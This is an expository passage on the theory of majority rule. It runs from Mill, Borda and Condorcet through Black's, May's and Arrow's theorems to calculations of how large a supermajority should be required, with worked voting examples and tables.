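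### Mill's three proposals

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–73) admired Tocqueville and developed his argument about opinion. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill warned that society could punish people through disapproval as well as law, and that this social tyranny was harder to escape because it reached further into private life. He thought it harmed everyone, including people without unusual beliefs or habits. A suppressed opinion might be true or partly true, and even a false one, if expressed, would make people remember the reasons for their own beliefs.

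Mill proposed a limit on the subjects over which society has authority. Society may use force or social pressure against a person only to prevent harm to others, not merely for the person's own good. A majority may therefore ban drunken driving, but not drinking at home. Deciding what counts as harm is difficult. Mill quoted a prohibition campaigner who said that the sale of alcohol violated his rights by creating disorder and poverty. Social pressure is also hard to limit, because Mill accepted that people are free to avoid someone they dislike. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that a protected private sphere can also raise logical problems.

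In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill supported proportional representation, which gives parties or groups seats in proportion to their votes, and favoured a scheme devised by the lawyer Thomas Hare. Suppose 100,000 voters elect ten members from ten equal districts, and the same party wins each district by 60% to 40%, taking all ten seats. Under Hare's scheme, any 10,000 voters across the country can combine to elect a member, so the smaller party can win four seats.

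The minority would still lose by six votes to four if the parties disagreed, but it could speak, question ministers and look for allies. Mill also wanted to prevent a minority from ruling by accident. If a party wins 51% of the vote in six of the ten districts and none in the other four, it controls the assembly with less than 31% of all votes.

Mill feared that manual workers, who would be a majority if everyone could vote, might pass laws that favoured their own class, so he proposed extra votes for the educated. In *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859) he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. He thought anyone, however poor, should be able to qualify for extra votes by passing an examination. He also insisted that the educated should never be able to outvote everyone else combined. In a town with 800 labourers, each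 with one vote, and 150 professionals, six votes per professional would break this rule by giving them 900 votes in total, while five would keep them to 750.

Mill's plan assumes that education makes people fairer as well as better informed. Lawyers and doctors have their own interests, and his limit does not stop them from joining with employers to outvote labourers. Mill later admitted that nobody had favoured the proposal.

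### Three remedies that people confuse

Madison mainly tried to make oppressive majorities harder to form, Calhoun wanted to give each major group a veto, and Mill wanted to put some questions beyond majority control through his principle of liberty. Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, of whom 600 belong to one church, 250 to another and 150 to neither. The larger church wants to close the smaller one's schools.

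| Remedy | Effect on the plan | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Let a larger country decide, where the first church has 30% of voters | Needs allies to pass | The church may find them |
| Give each church a veto | The smaller church blocks it | Either church can block other laws, and the 150 have no veto |
| Protect religious schools as a constitutional right | Courts overturn it | Judges may not enforce the right, or voters may repeal it |

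A supermajority threshold lets any large enough minority block a measure, while a group veto belongs to a particular group. If the town required two thirds, the larger church's 600 votes would not be enough to close the schools. Any 334 voters could block the closure, but the smaller church has only 250 members and would need 84 others to join them. If the larger church had 700 members, it could close the schools on its own. The two rules are easy to confuse, and Calhoun added to the confusion by treating "check", "veto" and "balance of power" as names for the same thing. Madison's checks made the branches of government obstruct one another, without giving any section of the population its own veto.

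Rights can also fail when they are poorly enforced or later repealed. The Black Pennsylvanians Tocqueville asked about had the right to vote, but local magistrates did not protect it. In 1838 the state's voters narrowly approved a constitution that restricted the vote to white men.

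## From Condorcet's cycle to Arrow's theorem, 1781 to 1952

Madison, Calhoun and Mill worried about what a majority might do to everyone else, and they assumed that a majority wants something definite. This is true when there are only two options, unless the vote is tied. With three or more, different majorities may want different things, and the winner can depend on how the group counts its votes. Two members of the French Academy of Sciences, Borda and Condorcet, showed this in the late eighteenth century. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting.

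### A winner who would lose to every rival

Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–99), an engineer, first presented his ideas to the Academy in 1770, and they appeared in its volume for 1781. *On elections by ballot* showed that the candidate with the most votes is certain to be the one the voters prefer only when there are two candidates. Most people had assumed that this was always true. Suppose 21 people vote, eight for A, seven for B and six for C, so that A wins by plurality. If the 13 people who voted for B or C all think A the worst of the three, A would lose by 13 to 8 against either B or C alone. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a third, weaker than both.

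Borda's remedy was the points method that Cusanus had proposed in the 1430s, which with three candidates gives 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and last place. He defended the equal gaps between points by arguing that a ballot gives no reason to think a voter's second choice is closer to the first than to the third.

In Borda's example, C wins on points and beats each rival head to head. But if the same 21 voters keep their first choices and have different second choices, three methods can elect three different candidates.

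| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 5 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

| Candidate | First choices | Borda's count | Head to head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | (8 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (11 × 1) = 39 | Loses to B 8–13 and to C 10–11 |
| B | 7 | (7 × 3) + (9 × 2) + (5 × 1) = 44 | Beats A 13–8, loses to C 10–11 |
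| C | 6 | (6 × 3) + (10 × 2) + (5 × 1) = 43 | Beats A 11–10 and B 11–10 |

A wins by plurality, B wins Borda's count, and C is the Condorcet winner. Borda proved that his count gives the same result as adding up the votes each candidate would receive in head-to-head contests. B would receive 13 votes against A and 10 against C, for a total of 23, while C would receive 11 against each rival, for a total of 22. B finishes ahead of C because of its large win over A. Condorcet's method ignores the size of each win, so C wins by beating both A and B.

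Borda also calculated what share of the vote a plurality winner needs to be certain of winning on points too. With *m* candidates, the share must be more than (*m* − 1)/*m*, which is two thirds for three candidates and three quarters for four. If there are at least as many candidates as voters, only a unanimous vote guarantees a win on points. Borda noticed that Poland, where any nobleman could stand for king, required a unanimous election.

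### Condorcet's cycle

Condorcet thought a group should choose the option that beats every other head to head, but in 1785 he found that there may not be one. Three voters can produce the same kind of majority cycle as the council that disagreed about its vacant site:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Borda's count doesn't help, because each option gets 6 points. A two-thirds threshold doesn't help either, because every majority here is exactly two thirds. A higher threshold would break this cycle.

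Miller points out that a cycle always involves at least three different majorities, with no member common to them all.

Miller also describes McGarvey's 1953 theorem that any pattern of head-to-head wins and losses can arise from some set of voters. Two voters who both prefer X to Y but disagree about every other pair make X beat Y and cancel out on the rest. Adding two such voters for each pair produces the whole pattern, so four options, which have six pairs, need at most twelve voters. The theorem does not show how often real votes form cycles.

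### Black's median voter

In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black identified a common situation in which majority voting cannot produce a cycle. Vlek explains in *Duncan Black* that Black imagined a committee that votes on every motion against every other and adopts the one that beats all the rest, if there is one. Black proved that such a motion always exists if the motions can be ordered along a line and every member has single-peaked preferences, meaning that each member has a favourite point on the line and likes options less and less in either direction from it.

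Suppose five councillors are deciding how much to spend on a library, and their favourite sums are £2 million, £4 million, £5 million, £9 million and £10 million. The median, £5 million, wins a vote against any larger sum because the three councillors who want £5 million or less prefer it, and against any smaller sum because the three who want £5 million or more prefer it. The median voter's favourite therefore beats every alternative.

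If the biggest spender wanted £50 million instead of £10 million, the average of the five favourites would rise from £6 million to £14 million, but £5 million would still win. This makes the result hard to shift by exaggeration, but it also means that the strength of the other four's preferences doesn't count.

Pliny's case in the Roman Senate fits Black's theorem. The three options, acquittal, banishment and death, range from lenient to severe. On Whitton's figures, the median senator wanted banishment, so banishment was the Condorcet winner.

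With single-peaked preferences, nobody ranks the middle of three options last. In Condorcet's cycle, each option is somebody's last choice, so no arrangement of the three on a line makes every voter's preferences single-peaked. Real preferences can also break this condition. For example, a voter might think a half-hearted war worse than either fighting with full force or withdrawing. Black's guarantee also needs an odd number of voters, since ties can upset the group's ranking when the number is even. A group with an even number can add one fixed ranking to the count as the vote of a "phantom" member, an idea that Moulin introduced in 1980.

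### Adding a second dimension

The guarantee no longer holds when the options differ in two ways. Suppose three councillors are setting a budget for parks and policing, in millions of pounds. Ann wants to spend 2 on parks and 2 on policing, Ben wants 8 and 2, and Cara wants 5 and 8. Each councillor prefers whichever budget is closer to their own on a graph of parks spending against policing spending. The table gives the distances.

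| Budget (parks, policing) | From Ann (2, 2) | From Ben (8, 2) | From Cara (5, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (5, 2) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Q (6, 4) | 4.5 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| R (4, 5) | 3.6 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Budget P combines the median for parks with the median for policing. But Ben and Cara prefer Q to P, Ann and Cara prefer R to Q, and Ann and Ben prefer P to R, so the three budgets form a cycle.

A majority could defeat any other budget too. If a budget is off the straight line between two councillors' favourites, moving it slightly towards that line brings it closer to both, and they will vote for the change. The lines between the three favourites form a triangle, and no point lies on all three sides, so two councillors can always agree on a change they both prefer. If all three favourites had been on one line, Black's result would have held.

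Two yes-or-no questions can also produce a cycle. In an example of Miller's, two minorities each lose on a different question and care more about that question than about the one they win, so they join forces to reject the pair of options that majorities support separately. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff 1991) shows that raising the majority required to 64% restores an unbeatable outcome under certain conditions.

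### May's theorem for two options

None of these problems arises when there are only two options. The mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is then the only rule that meets four conditions. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, allows voters to support either option or be indifferent, and the result may be a win for either side or a tie. The conditions, under their usual modern names, are:

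- **Universal domain.** Every possible combination of votes produces exactly one of these results.
- **Anonymity.** If voters exchange votes with one another, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality.** If every vote switches to the opposite side, so does the result.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If an option is winning or tied and then gains support, with no other votes changing, it wins.

Hansen (2009) sets out the proof in a few lines in *Kenneth O. May*. It begins with equal numbers of votes on each side. If the rule made one option the winner, neutrality would require the other to win when all the votes switched. But the totals would still be equal, and anonymity means that only the totals matter, so the result could not change. The rule must therefore declare a tie. By positive responsiveness, one extra vote for either option makes it the winner, and more votes for that option cannot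 undo the win.

Any other rule must break at least one condition. For supermajority rules, it depends on what happens when a proposal falls short.

| Rule, in a body of 100 | Condition broken | How |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds for a change, otherwise the status quo stays | Neutrality | The status quo wins whether the vote is 60–40 or 40–60 |
| Absolute majority for a change, otherwise the status quo stays | Neutrality | With 15 abstaining, the status quo wins at 45–40 and at 40–45 |
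| Unanimity for a change, otherwise the status quo stays | Neutrality | One opponent defeats 99 supporters, but one supporter cannot defeat 99 opponents |
| Two thirds for either option, otherwise a tie | Positive responsiveness | A vote of 50–50 is a tie, and so is 51–49 |
| Unanimity for either option, otherwise a tie | Positive responsiveness | A vote of 98–2 is a tie, and so is 99–1 |

Weighted voting breaks anonymity. So does Calhoun's concurrent majority, because the result depends on which groups the supporters belong to.

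May's theorem is a strong argument for simple majority if the four conditions are the right ones. But none of them concerns whether the decision is correct, whether it respects anyone's rights or how much the voters care, so three of the old complaints against majority voting remain unanswered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also accepts that violating neutrality may be justifiable, as when a jury presumes innocence.

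May thought his result could also settle choices among more than two options, since a group could vote on them two at a time. Hansen quotes Arrow's reply that this works only if the group's choices between pairs are consistent. Arrow added that with three or more options, plurality voting and adding up ranks also meet May's conditions.

### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow discovered his theorem while he was a graduate student. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* begins with the observation that capitalist democracies make social choices mainly through voting and markets. Borda and Condorcet had each studied particular voting methods, but Arrow listed the properties a good method should have and asked which methods have them.

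The method takes each voter's ranking of the options, with ties allowed, and produces a ranking for the group. In the formal version, *f* is the method, *n* is the number of voters and Rᵢ is voter *i*'s ranking. The notation *x*Rᵢ*y* means that voter *i* thinks *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *x*Pᵢ*y* means that *i* strictly prefers *x* to *y*. R and P without a subscript refer to the group's ranking.

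| Condition | In plain words | Formally |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works whatever rankings the voters have | *f*(R₁, …, Rₙ) is defined for every list of *n* rankings |
| Social ordering | The group's ranking is consistent and never a cycle | For all *x*, *y* and *z*: *x*R*y* or *y*R*x*; and if *x*R*y* and *y*R*z*, then *x*R*z* |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, so does the group | If *x*Pᵢ*y* for every *i*, then *x*P*y* |
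| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how voters rank those two | If every Rᵢ ranks *x* and *y* as Rᵢ* does, *f*(R₁, …, Rₙ) ranks them as *f*(R₁*, …, Rₙ*) does |
| Non-dictatorship | No one voter's preferences always prevail | There is no voter *d* such that *x*P*d* *y* implies *x*P*y* for all *x* and *y* and every list of rankings |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the standard form of the result, which is that no method meets all five conditions if there are more than two options and a finite number of voters.

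Head-to-head majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, which it fails because of Condorcet's cycle. Borda's count violates independence. Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, give an example with 100 voters and four candidates. Of these voters, 47 rank the candidates X, Y, Z, W, 49 rank them Y, Z, X, W, and four rank them W, X, Y, Z. With 4 points for first place, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for last, Y beats X by 345 to 298. If every voter puts Z last and keeps the other three candidates in the same order, X beats Y by 347 to 345, even though no voter has changed their mind about X and Y.

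### Why no method can meet them all

Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove the theorem in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* by building a Condorcet cycle out of the smallest group that can impose its preference on everyone else. In a simplified version of the argument, we assume that a method meets the first four conditions and show that it has a dictator. A group "wins" on A against B if the method ranks A above B whenever everyone in the group prefers A and everyone outside it prefers B.

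1. **At least one group wins.** By the Pareto condition, all the voters together win on every pair.

2. **A group that wins on one pair wins on every pair.** Suppose a group wins on A against B. Let its members rank the options A, B, C, and let everyone else rank them B, C, A. The method puts A above B because the group wins, and B above C because everyone agrees. To be consistent, it must put A above C, though only the group prefers A to C. By independence, the position of B makes no difference to this, so the group also wins on A against C. Similar arrangements of the rankings cover the other pairs.

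3. **The smallest winning group has one member.** Suppose it had more. Divide it into two smaller parts, and let the first part rank the options A, B, C, the second part C, A, B, and everyone outside the group B, C, A. Both parts prefer A to B, so the method puts A above B. Only the second part prefers C to B, and it is too small to win, so B must rank at least as high as C. Only the first part prefers A to C, and it is also too small to win, so C must rank at least as high as A. That puts B at least as high as A, which contradicts the first result.

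4. **That member is a dictator.** Let this person rank the options A, C, B. Let everyone else put C first and rank A and B however they like. The method puts A above C because this person wins on every pair, and C above B because everyone agrees, so it puts A above B. What the others thought about A and B made no difference. By independence, this is true wherever C stands, and the same argument works for any pair.

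When three people vote by majority, the smallest winning group has two members, and the rankings in step 3 are the ones in Condorcet's cycle. Livson and Prokopenko also prove the stronger result that if a method meets all the conditions except social ordering, some set of rankings will produce a cycle containing every option, so the method can't determine even a first choice.

### What the theorem does and does not establish

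Arrow's theorem covers every voting method that uses only rankings, including supermajority rules and points systems as well as simple majority. It does not apply to choices between two options, where majority voting meets all five conditions. With three or more options, every such method breaks at least one condition for some possible set of rankings, but the theorem doesn't show that such rankings are common or that all methods are equally bad. William Riker went further in 1982 and used the theorem to argue that the will of the people is an illusion.

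Most voting methods break one of the theorem's other conditions, so it does not mean that every democracy has a hidden dictator. Arrow's definition of a dictator is also broader than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a committee of three that votes by majority. One member, Zelig, has no opinions of his own and always agrees with whoever sits nearest. He is therefore always on the winning side, which makes him a dictator in Arrow's sense, though he is only a follower. This can happen because his habit limits the combinations of rankings that can arise in the committee.

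The conditions conflict only when all of them are required. *Salvaging Majority Rule* (Starr and Kravitz 2009) lists what a group could do if it gave up one condition but still required a consistent ranking. It could drop non-dictatorship and appoint a king, or drop the Pareto condition and write a fixed ranking into the constitution, ignoring the voters. The only appealing options are to drop independence and use Borda's count, or to drop unrestricted domain and use majority voting.

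### Three replies to Arrow

One reply is that a voting method only has to work for preferences that people actually have. If the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line, majority voting meets the other four conditions, provided no single voter is always the median. But not every restriction on preferences prevents cycles. Suppose three people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice. Whatever division they start with, two of them can vote to take some of the third person's slice and share it. A 2013 study by List and colleagues, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that discussion sometimes makes preferences more orderly.

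Other critics object to the demand for a full and consistent ranking. James Buchanan argued in 1954 that Arrow was treating a group as if it were a person. Arrow replied that without consistency, the outcome could depend on the path the group took to reach it. A weaker condition, which requires consistency only of strict preferences and not of ties, is enough to prevent that. Under this condition, a group could rank A equal to B, and B equal to C, but still prefer A to C.

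Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that this relaxation does little good if Arrow's other conditions stay in place. It allows only oligarchies, in which a group of voters gets its way whenever its members all agree, and any member can keep the collective ranking from placing an option above one he or she prefers. The group could include everyone, but then every voter has a veto, as in the Polish Diet.

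A society could also choose only a winner instead of ranking all the options. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, suggest that when there is no Condorcet winner, the winner should be drawn at random from the smallest set of options that each beat every option outside the set. In Condorcet's cycle, that means drawing lots among all three options. Miller shows that with four or more options, the set can include one that every voter thinks is worse than another member, so the lottery could pick an option that everyone wants to replace.

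The remaining reply is to use more information, as Borda's count does by considering where each option stands in the whole ranking. Gerry Mackie defends the idea with the US presidential election of 2000. Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln seem irrelevant to a comparison of Al Gore and George W. Bush, but their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, are less obviously so. Iain McLean objects that giving up independence makes a method much easier to manipulate. When critics made a similar point to Borda, he is said to have answered that his scheme was for honest people.

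Voters could also grade the options. Suppose the three voters in Condorcet's cycle give the following grades, which match their rankings.

| Option | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Median grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Terrible | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| B | Good | Good | Terrible | Good |
| C | Poor | Poor | Excellent | Poor |

The median grades put B first, A second and C third, so there is no cycle. With an odd number of voters, ranking options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions once we rewrite them for grades. But B wins even though voters 1 and 3 both prefer A. Grading also requires people to mean roughly the same thing by "good". Michael Morreau has shown that if their standards could differ widely, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's holds. Late in life, Arrow accepted that grades offered a possibility his theorem had left out.

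Numbers could give more information than grades by recording how strongly each person prefers one option to another. But Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result holds even with such numbers, unless we can also compare the strength of different people's preferences.

### Majority rule against its rivals

If every method fails somewhere, we can still ask which one fails least. Dasgupta and Maskin answer this for five conditions: the Pareto condition, anonymity, neutrality, independence and decisiveness. They use "independence" to mean that a winner still wins if losing candidates drop out, and "decisiveness" to mean that there is a single winner except in rare ties. They call the head-to-head method "majority rule" and say a method "works well" for a range of rankings if it meets all five conditions whenever the voters' rankings come from that range.

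Their main theorem has two parts. First, if any method works well for a range of rankings, majority rule does too. Second, if a method disagrees with majority rule in a range where majority rule works well, then majority rule works well in some range where that method does not. The second part leaves aside disagreements in special cases such as exact ties.

| Method | When it works well, for every three options |
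|---|---|
| Majority rule | The range does not contain three rankings that form a Condorcet cycle |
| Plurality | At least one of the three is never anyone's favourite |
| Borda's count | Everyone agrees that one of the three is the best, or the worst, or in the middle |

If an election has a left, a centre and a right candidate, and nobody ranks the centre last, only four rankings are possible. These cannot produce a cycle, so majority rule works well. Plurality does not work well because each candidate may be somebody's favourite, nor does Borda's count, because voters disagree about each candidate's place in the ranking.

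Majority rule can also work when voters are polarised in certain ways. In the French presidential election of 2002, polls suggested that nearly everyone ranked the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen either first or last of the three main candidates. A cycle was therefore very unlikely, because it can occur only if each candidate is some voter's second choice. A two-thirds rule meets the first four conditions for any range of rankings but is often indecisive. If X leads Y by 60% to 40%, neither has the two thirds needed to eliminate the other.

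In their 2020 paper, Dasgupta and Maskin add the requirement that no group of voters can gain by misreporting its preferences. They prove that wherever any method can meet this requirement and the other five, only majority rule does.

These results are about which ranges of rankings a method can handle, not how often those rankings occur. They also assume a very large electorate in which nobody is indifferent between any two candidates. Supporters of Borda's count can reply that they never accepted independence, and supporters of supermajorities can reply that they never accepted neutrality. Dasgupta and Maskin think neutrality is hard to dispute in an election, but they accept that a society might want to favour the status quo on constitutional amendments by requiring overwhelming support for changes.

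## Calculating how large a majority to require, 1962 to 2025

A group that wants to favour the status quo must decide how large a majority to require for change. Rousseau gave two rules of thumb in 1762, quoted in *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity* (Pongou and Tondji, 2020). The graver the question, the closer the winning side should come to unanimity, and the more urgent the question, the smaller the majority that should be enough. Since 1962, economists and political scientists have tried to replace these rules with numbers. Their answers range from one half to unanimity, mainly because they assume different purposes for the threshold.

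### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which questions will be put to a vote. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, this person estimates two costs.

The external cost is the harm that other people's decisions will do to the person. It is highest when any single member can act in the name of the group. If any resident could order repairs to their own street at the taxpayers' expense, the town would spend far too much on streets. The cost falls as the threshold rises and reaches zero at unanimity, because nobody has to accept a decision that harms them.

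The decision cost is the time and effort it takes to get enough people to agree. It rises slowly at low thresholds, because a proposal's supporters can turn to someone else if one member demands too much. Near unanimity they need almost everyone, so each member can hold out for most of the gain. Buchanan and Tullock also include the value of agreements that are never reached, and think the total could approach infinity in a large group.

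The best threshold has the lowest sum of the two costs. Suppose *q* is the required share of the votes, and a member expects an external cost of £600 × (1 − *q*) and a decision cost of £500 × *q*².

| Threshold | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £480 | £20 | £500 |
| 40% | £360 | £80 | £440 |
| 50% | £300 | £125 | £425 |
| 60% | £240 | £180 | £420 |
| 80% | £120 | £320 | £440 |
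| 100% | £0 | £500 | £500 |

The best threshold here is 60%. If we replace £600 with *a* and £500 with *b*, the total is lowest at *q* = *a*/(2*b*), so one half is best only when *a* and *b* are equal. The best threshold would rise to 90% if votes could take away people's property and *a* rose to £900, and fall to 30% if the questions were trivial and *a* fell to £300.

Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a group should use different thresholds for different subjects, with the strictest for decisions that change people's property or other rights. They cited zoning rules that require near-consensus among neighbouring owners before a town changes the permitted use of a plot. In the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they treated decision costs as the only economic reason for accepting less than unanimity. They saw nothing special about a simple majority and thought 51% of the voters was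 not much better than 49%. They said anyone who disagreed would have to show that one of the cost curves bends sharply at one half.

There is a reason to expect such a bend. If 40% of the votes were enough, 45 members of a body of 100 could pass a law and another 45 could repeal it the same day. Thresholds of one half or less are safe only when decisions cannot conflict. *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (Rae, 1969) gives the example of the US Supreme Court, where four of the nine justices are enough to accept a case. Accepting one case does not stop the court from accepting another.

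Rae also doubted that the two costs could be added on a single scale. Buchanan and Tullock accepted that their analysis applies only when the person choosing the rule cannot predict who will usually win. They thought it had little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race or religion, where one group already has the advantage.

### How often members get their way

Rae looked for a measure he could calculate exactly. A group disappoints a member when it rejects a proposal she supports or adopts one she opposes. Rae asked which threshold makes these disappointments least frequent.

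Suppose a committee has five members, each equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, whatever the others think. For any one member, the number of supporters among the other four is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. If three votes are needed and she supports the proposal, it passes when at least two of the others also support it, which has a probability of 11/16. If she opposes it, it fails when at most two of the others support it, which also has a probability of 11/16.

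| Votes needed | Gets her way when in favour | Gets her way when against | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11/16 | 11/16 | 0.688 |
| 4 | 5/16 | 15/16 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 16/16 | 0.531 |

Raising the threshold from three to four blocks more of the changes she dislikes, but also more of the changes she wants. Lowering it does the reverse, so a threshold of two also gives 0.625 and a threshold of one gives 0.531.

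Taylor proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (1969) that simple majority is best for a committee of any size. Barbera and Jackson give a much shorter argument in *Choosing How to Choose* (2000). Siding with the majority satisfies more members than siding with the minority in every vote, so it must also satisfy the most members on average. Straffin found in *Majority rule and general decision rules* (1977) that simple majority is the only best rule for committees with an odd number of members, but not for those with an even number. In a committee of four, thresholds of two and three both give a member a 0.688 probability of getting the outcome they voted for.

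The result depends on treating an unwanted change and an unwanted rejection as equally bad. Rae pointed out that a conservative might mind the change more. If it is *w* times as bad, passing a proposal by three votes to two does more good than harm only if *w* is below 1.5, and passing one by four to one only if *w* is below 4. The best threshold is therefore three votes out of five when *w* is below 1.5, four when it is between 1.5 and 4, and five when it is higher. In a large group, the best threshold is *w*/(1 + *w*) of the votes. A two-thirds rule suits people who think an unwanted change is twice as bad as an unwanted rejection.

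The calculation also assumes that all members care equally and form their opinions independently. Rae noticed that even members with independent opinions have a reason to vote as a bloc. If three of the five settle every question by a vote among themselves and then vote together, each of the three gets her way with probability 12/16 instead of 11/16. The two outsiders lose all influence, so their probability drops to 8/16.

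The problem is worse when the camps are permanent. If the same three members always oppose the same two, simple majority gives the three their way every time and the two never, so members get their way 60% of the time on average. Under unanimity every proposal fails, so each camp gets its way about half the time. The average is lower, but a persistent minority would have good reason to prefer unanimity. When opinions are correlated, simple majority can even be worse for everyone. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, found cases in which every member, before knowing which side they will be on, would expect to do better under a different rule.

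### Thresholds that rule out cycles

Rae considered only proposals that a group accepts or rejects. When there are three or more options, a high enough threshold can also rule out majority cycles.

Suppose *n* voters rank *k* options, and a cycle runs through all of them, from A to B, B to C and so on back to A. The cycle has *k* steps, and each voter can agree with at most *k* − 1 of them, because anyone who agreed with all *k* would have to prefer A to itself. The voters can therefore supply at most *n*(*k* − 1) agreements between them. If one option needs *Q* votes to defeat another, the cycle requires *Q* agreements at each step, or *kQ* in all. It is impossible if *kQ* is greater than *n*(*k* − 1), which means that

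*Q* > *n*(*k* − 1)/*k*.

A threshold high enough to prevent a cycle through all *k* options also prevents shorter cycles, for which a lower threshold would be enough. The bound can't be reduced, because *k* equal groups of voters can always produce a cycle if they rank the options in the same circular order but each group starts at a different option. In a body of 100 voters, preventing cycles takes a threshold of 67 votes for three options, 76 for four, 91 for ten, and unanimity for 100.

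A similar bound applies when the options are points on a graph. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that with *d* dimensions, some option is always safe if defeating it takes more than *d*/(*d* + 1) of the votes. With two dimensions, this is two thirds. When Ann, Ben and Cara could not agree on budgets for parks and policing, two of the three councillors could always find a change they both preferred, so only a threshold above two thirds would have left any budget safe. *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) explains that this is the worst case in two dimensions.

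Caplin and Nalebuff reached a much lower figure by assuming a large electorate whose opinions fill the space between the extremes. Suppose each voter prefers whichever of two options is closer to their own favourite. A challenger then wins everyone on its side of a straight line between the two options. If the status quo is the average of the voters' favourites, a challenger very close to it can win almost everyone on one side of a line through that average. The threshold therefore depends on how unequally such a line can divide the voters.

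If their favourites are spread evenly over a triangle, the most unequal division comes from a line through the average and parallel to one side. It cuts off a smaller triangle whose sides are two thirds as long, and which therefore contains (2/3)² = 4/9 of the voters. The remaining 5/9, or 55.6%, are the most that any challenger can win. No other convex region, meaning one without gaps or dents, allows a more unequal division. In *d* dimensions the worst shape is a pyramid, and the largest possible share is

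1 − (*d*/(*d* + 1))ᵈ.

| Dimensions | Greenberg's worst case | Caplin and Nalebuff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |
| As the number grows without limit | 100% | 63.2% |

A threshold of 64% is therefore enough for any number of dimensions. The formula assumes that opinion is spread evenly, but the 63.2% ceiling also holds if opinion thins out gradually from a single centre, as in a bell curve. It fails if voters form separate camps. If each of the three councillors' favourite budgets were shared by a million people, two thirds of the voters could still defeat any budget, even under a 64% rule.

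The average voter's favourite is also unlikely to be the only safe option. When the options lie on a single line, a 64% rule protects every point with less than 64% of the voters on each side, and more than a quarter of voters have their favourite among those points. Whichever of them is already the status quo will stay in place, so the higher threshold makes decisions stable without moving the group towards the centre.

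### How often the cycles would occur

These bounds rule out every possible cycle, however unlikely. Balasko and Crès (1997), in *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules*, asked instead how often cycles would occur if every way of dividing the electorate among the possible rankings were equally likely. They found that cycles become rare once the threshold passes about 53%.

At a 54% threshold, their formula puts the chance of a cycle among seven options below 1 in 10⁵². But MacIver, in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, noticed that the formula is no use for small numbers of options. It gives an upper limit on the probability, and for three options at 54% that limit is 5.18, although no probability can exceed 1. MacIver therefore simulated the elections. With three options, about 6% had a cycle under simple majority, and about a quarter of those cycles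 remained at a 54% threshold. The threshold had to be 59% for three options and 57% for four to bring the chance of a cycle below one in a thousand.

Tovey (1997) explained the low figure for many options in *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*. Seven options can be ranked in 5,040 ways. If voters are scattered at random among these rankings, the share who prefer A to B is nearly always between 48% and 52%. A 54% threshold prevents cycles because hardly any option can defeat another, so the status quo nearly always wins. Real voters are not scattered at random, and MacIver adds that candidates may deliberately exploit their divisions, so the 54% figure is poor evidence of how a real electorate would behave.

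Crès and Ünver were puzzled that real thresholds are rarely above 70%, although elections involve dozens of issues. François Mitterrand stood for the French presidency in 1981 with 110 proposals. If each were a separate dimension, Greenberg's bound would be 110/111, or just over 99%. They attribute the lower thresholds to ideology, which makes a voter's position on a few broad questions predict their position on the rest. They cite research on the US Congress in which two dimensions nearly always explained more than 80% of the variation in members' votes. They also proved that if ideology links the issues at random, the average voter's favourite becomes almost certain to survive under simple majority as the number of issues grows.

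Pongou and Tondji offer another reason why a high threshold may be unnecessary. Most of the calculations above assume a single vote between the status quo and a challenger, but legislatures usually let members amend or withdraw a proposal before the final vote. In Condorcet's cycle, three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If A is the status quo, the second and third voters both prefer C. But if C is proposed, the first and second voters can amend it to B, which the third voter likes least. If she foresees this, she will not try to replace A.

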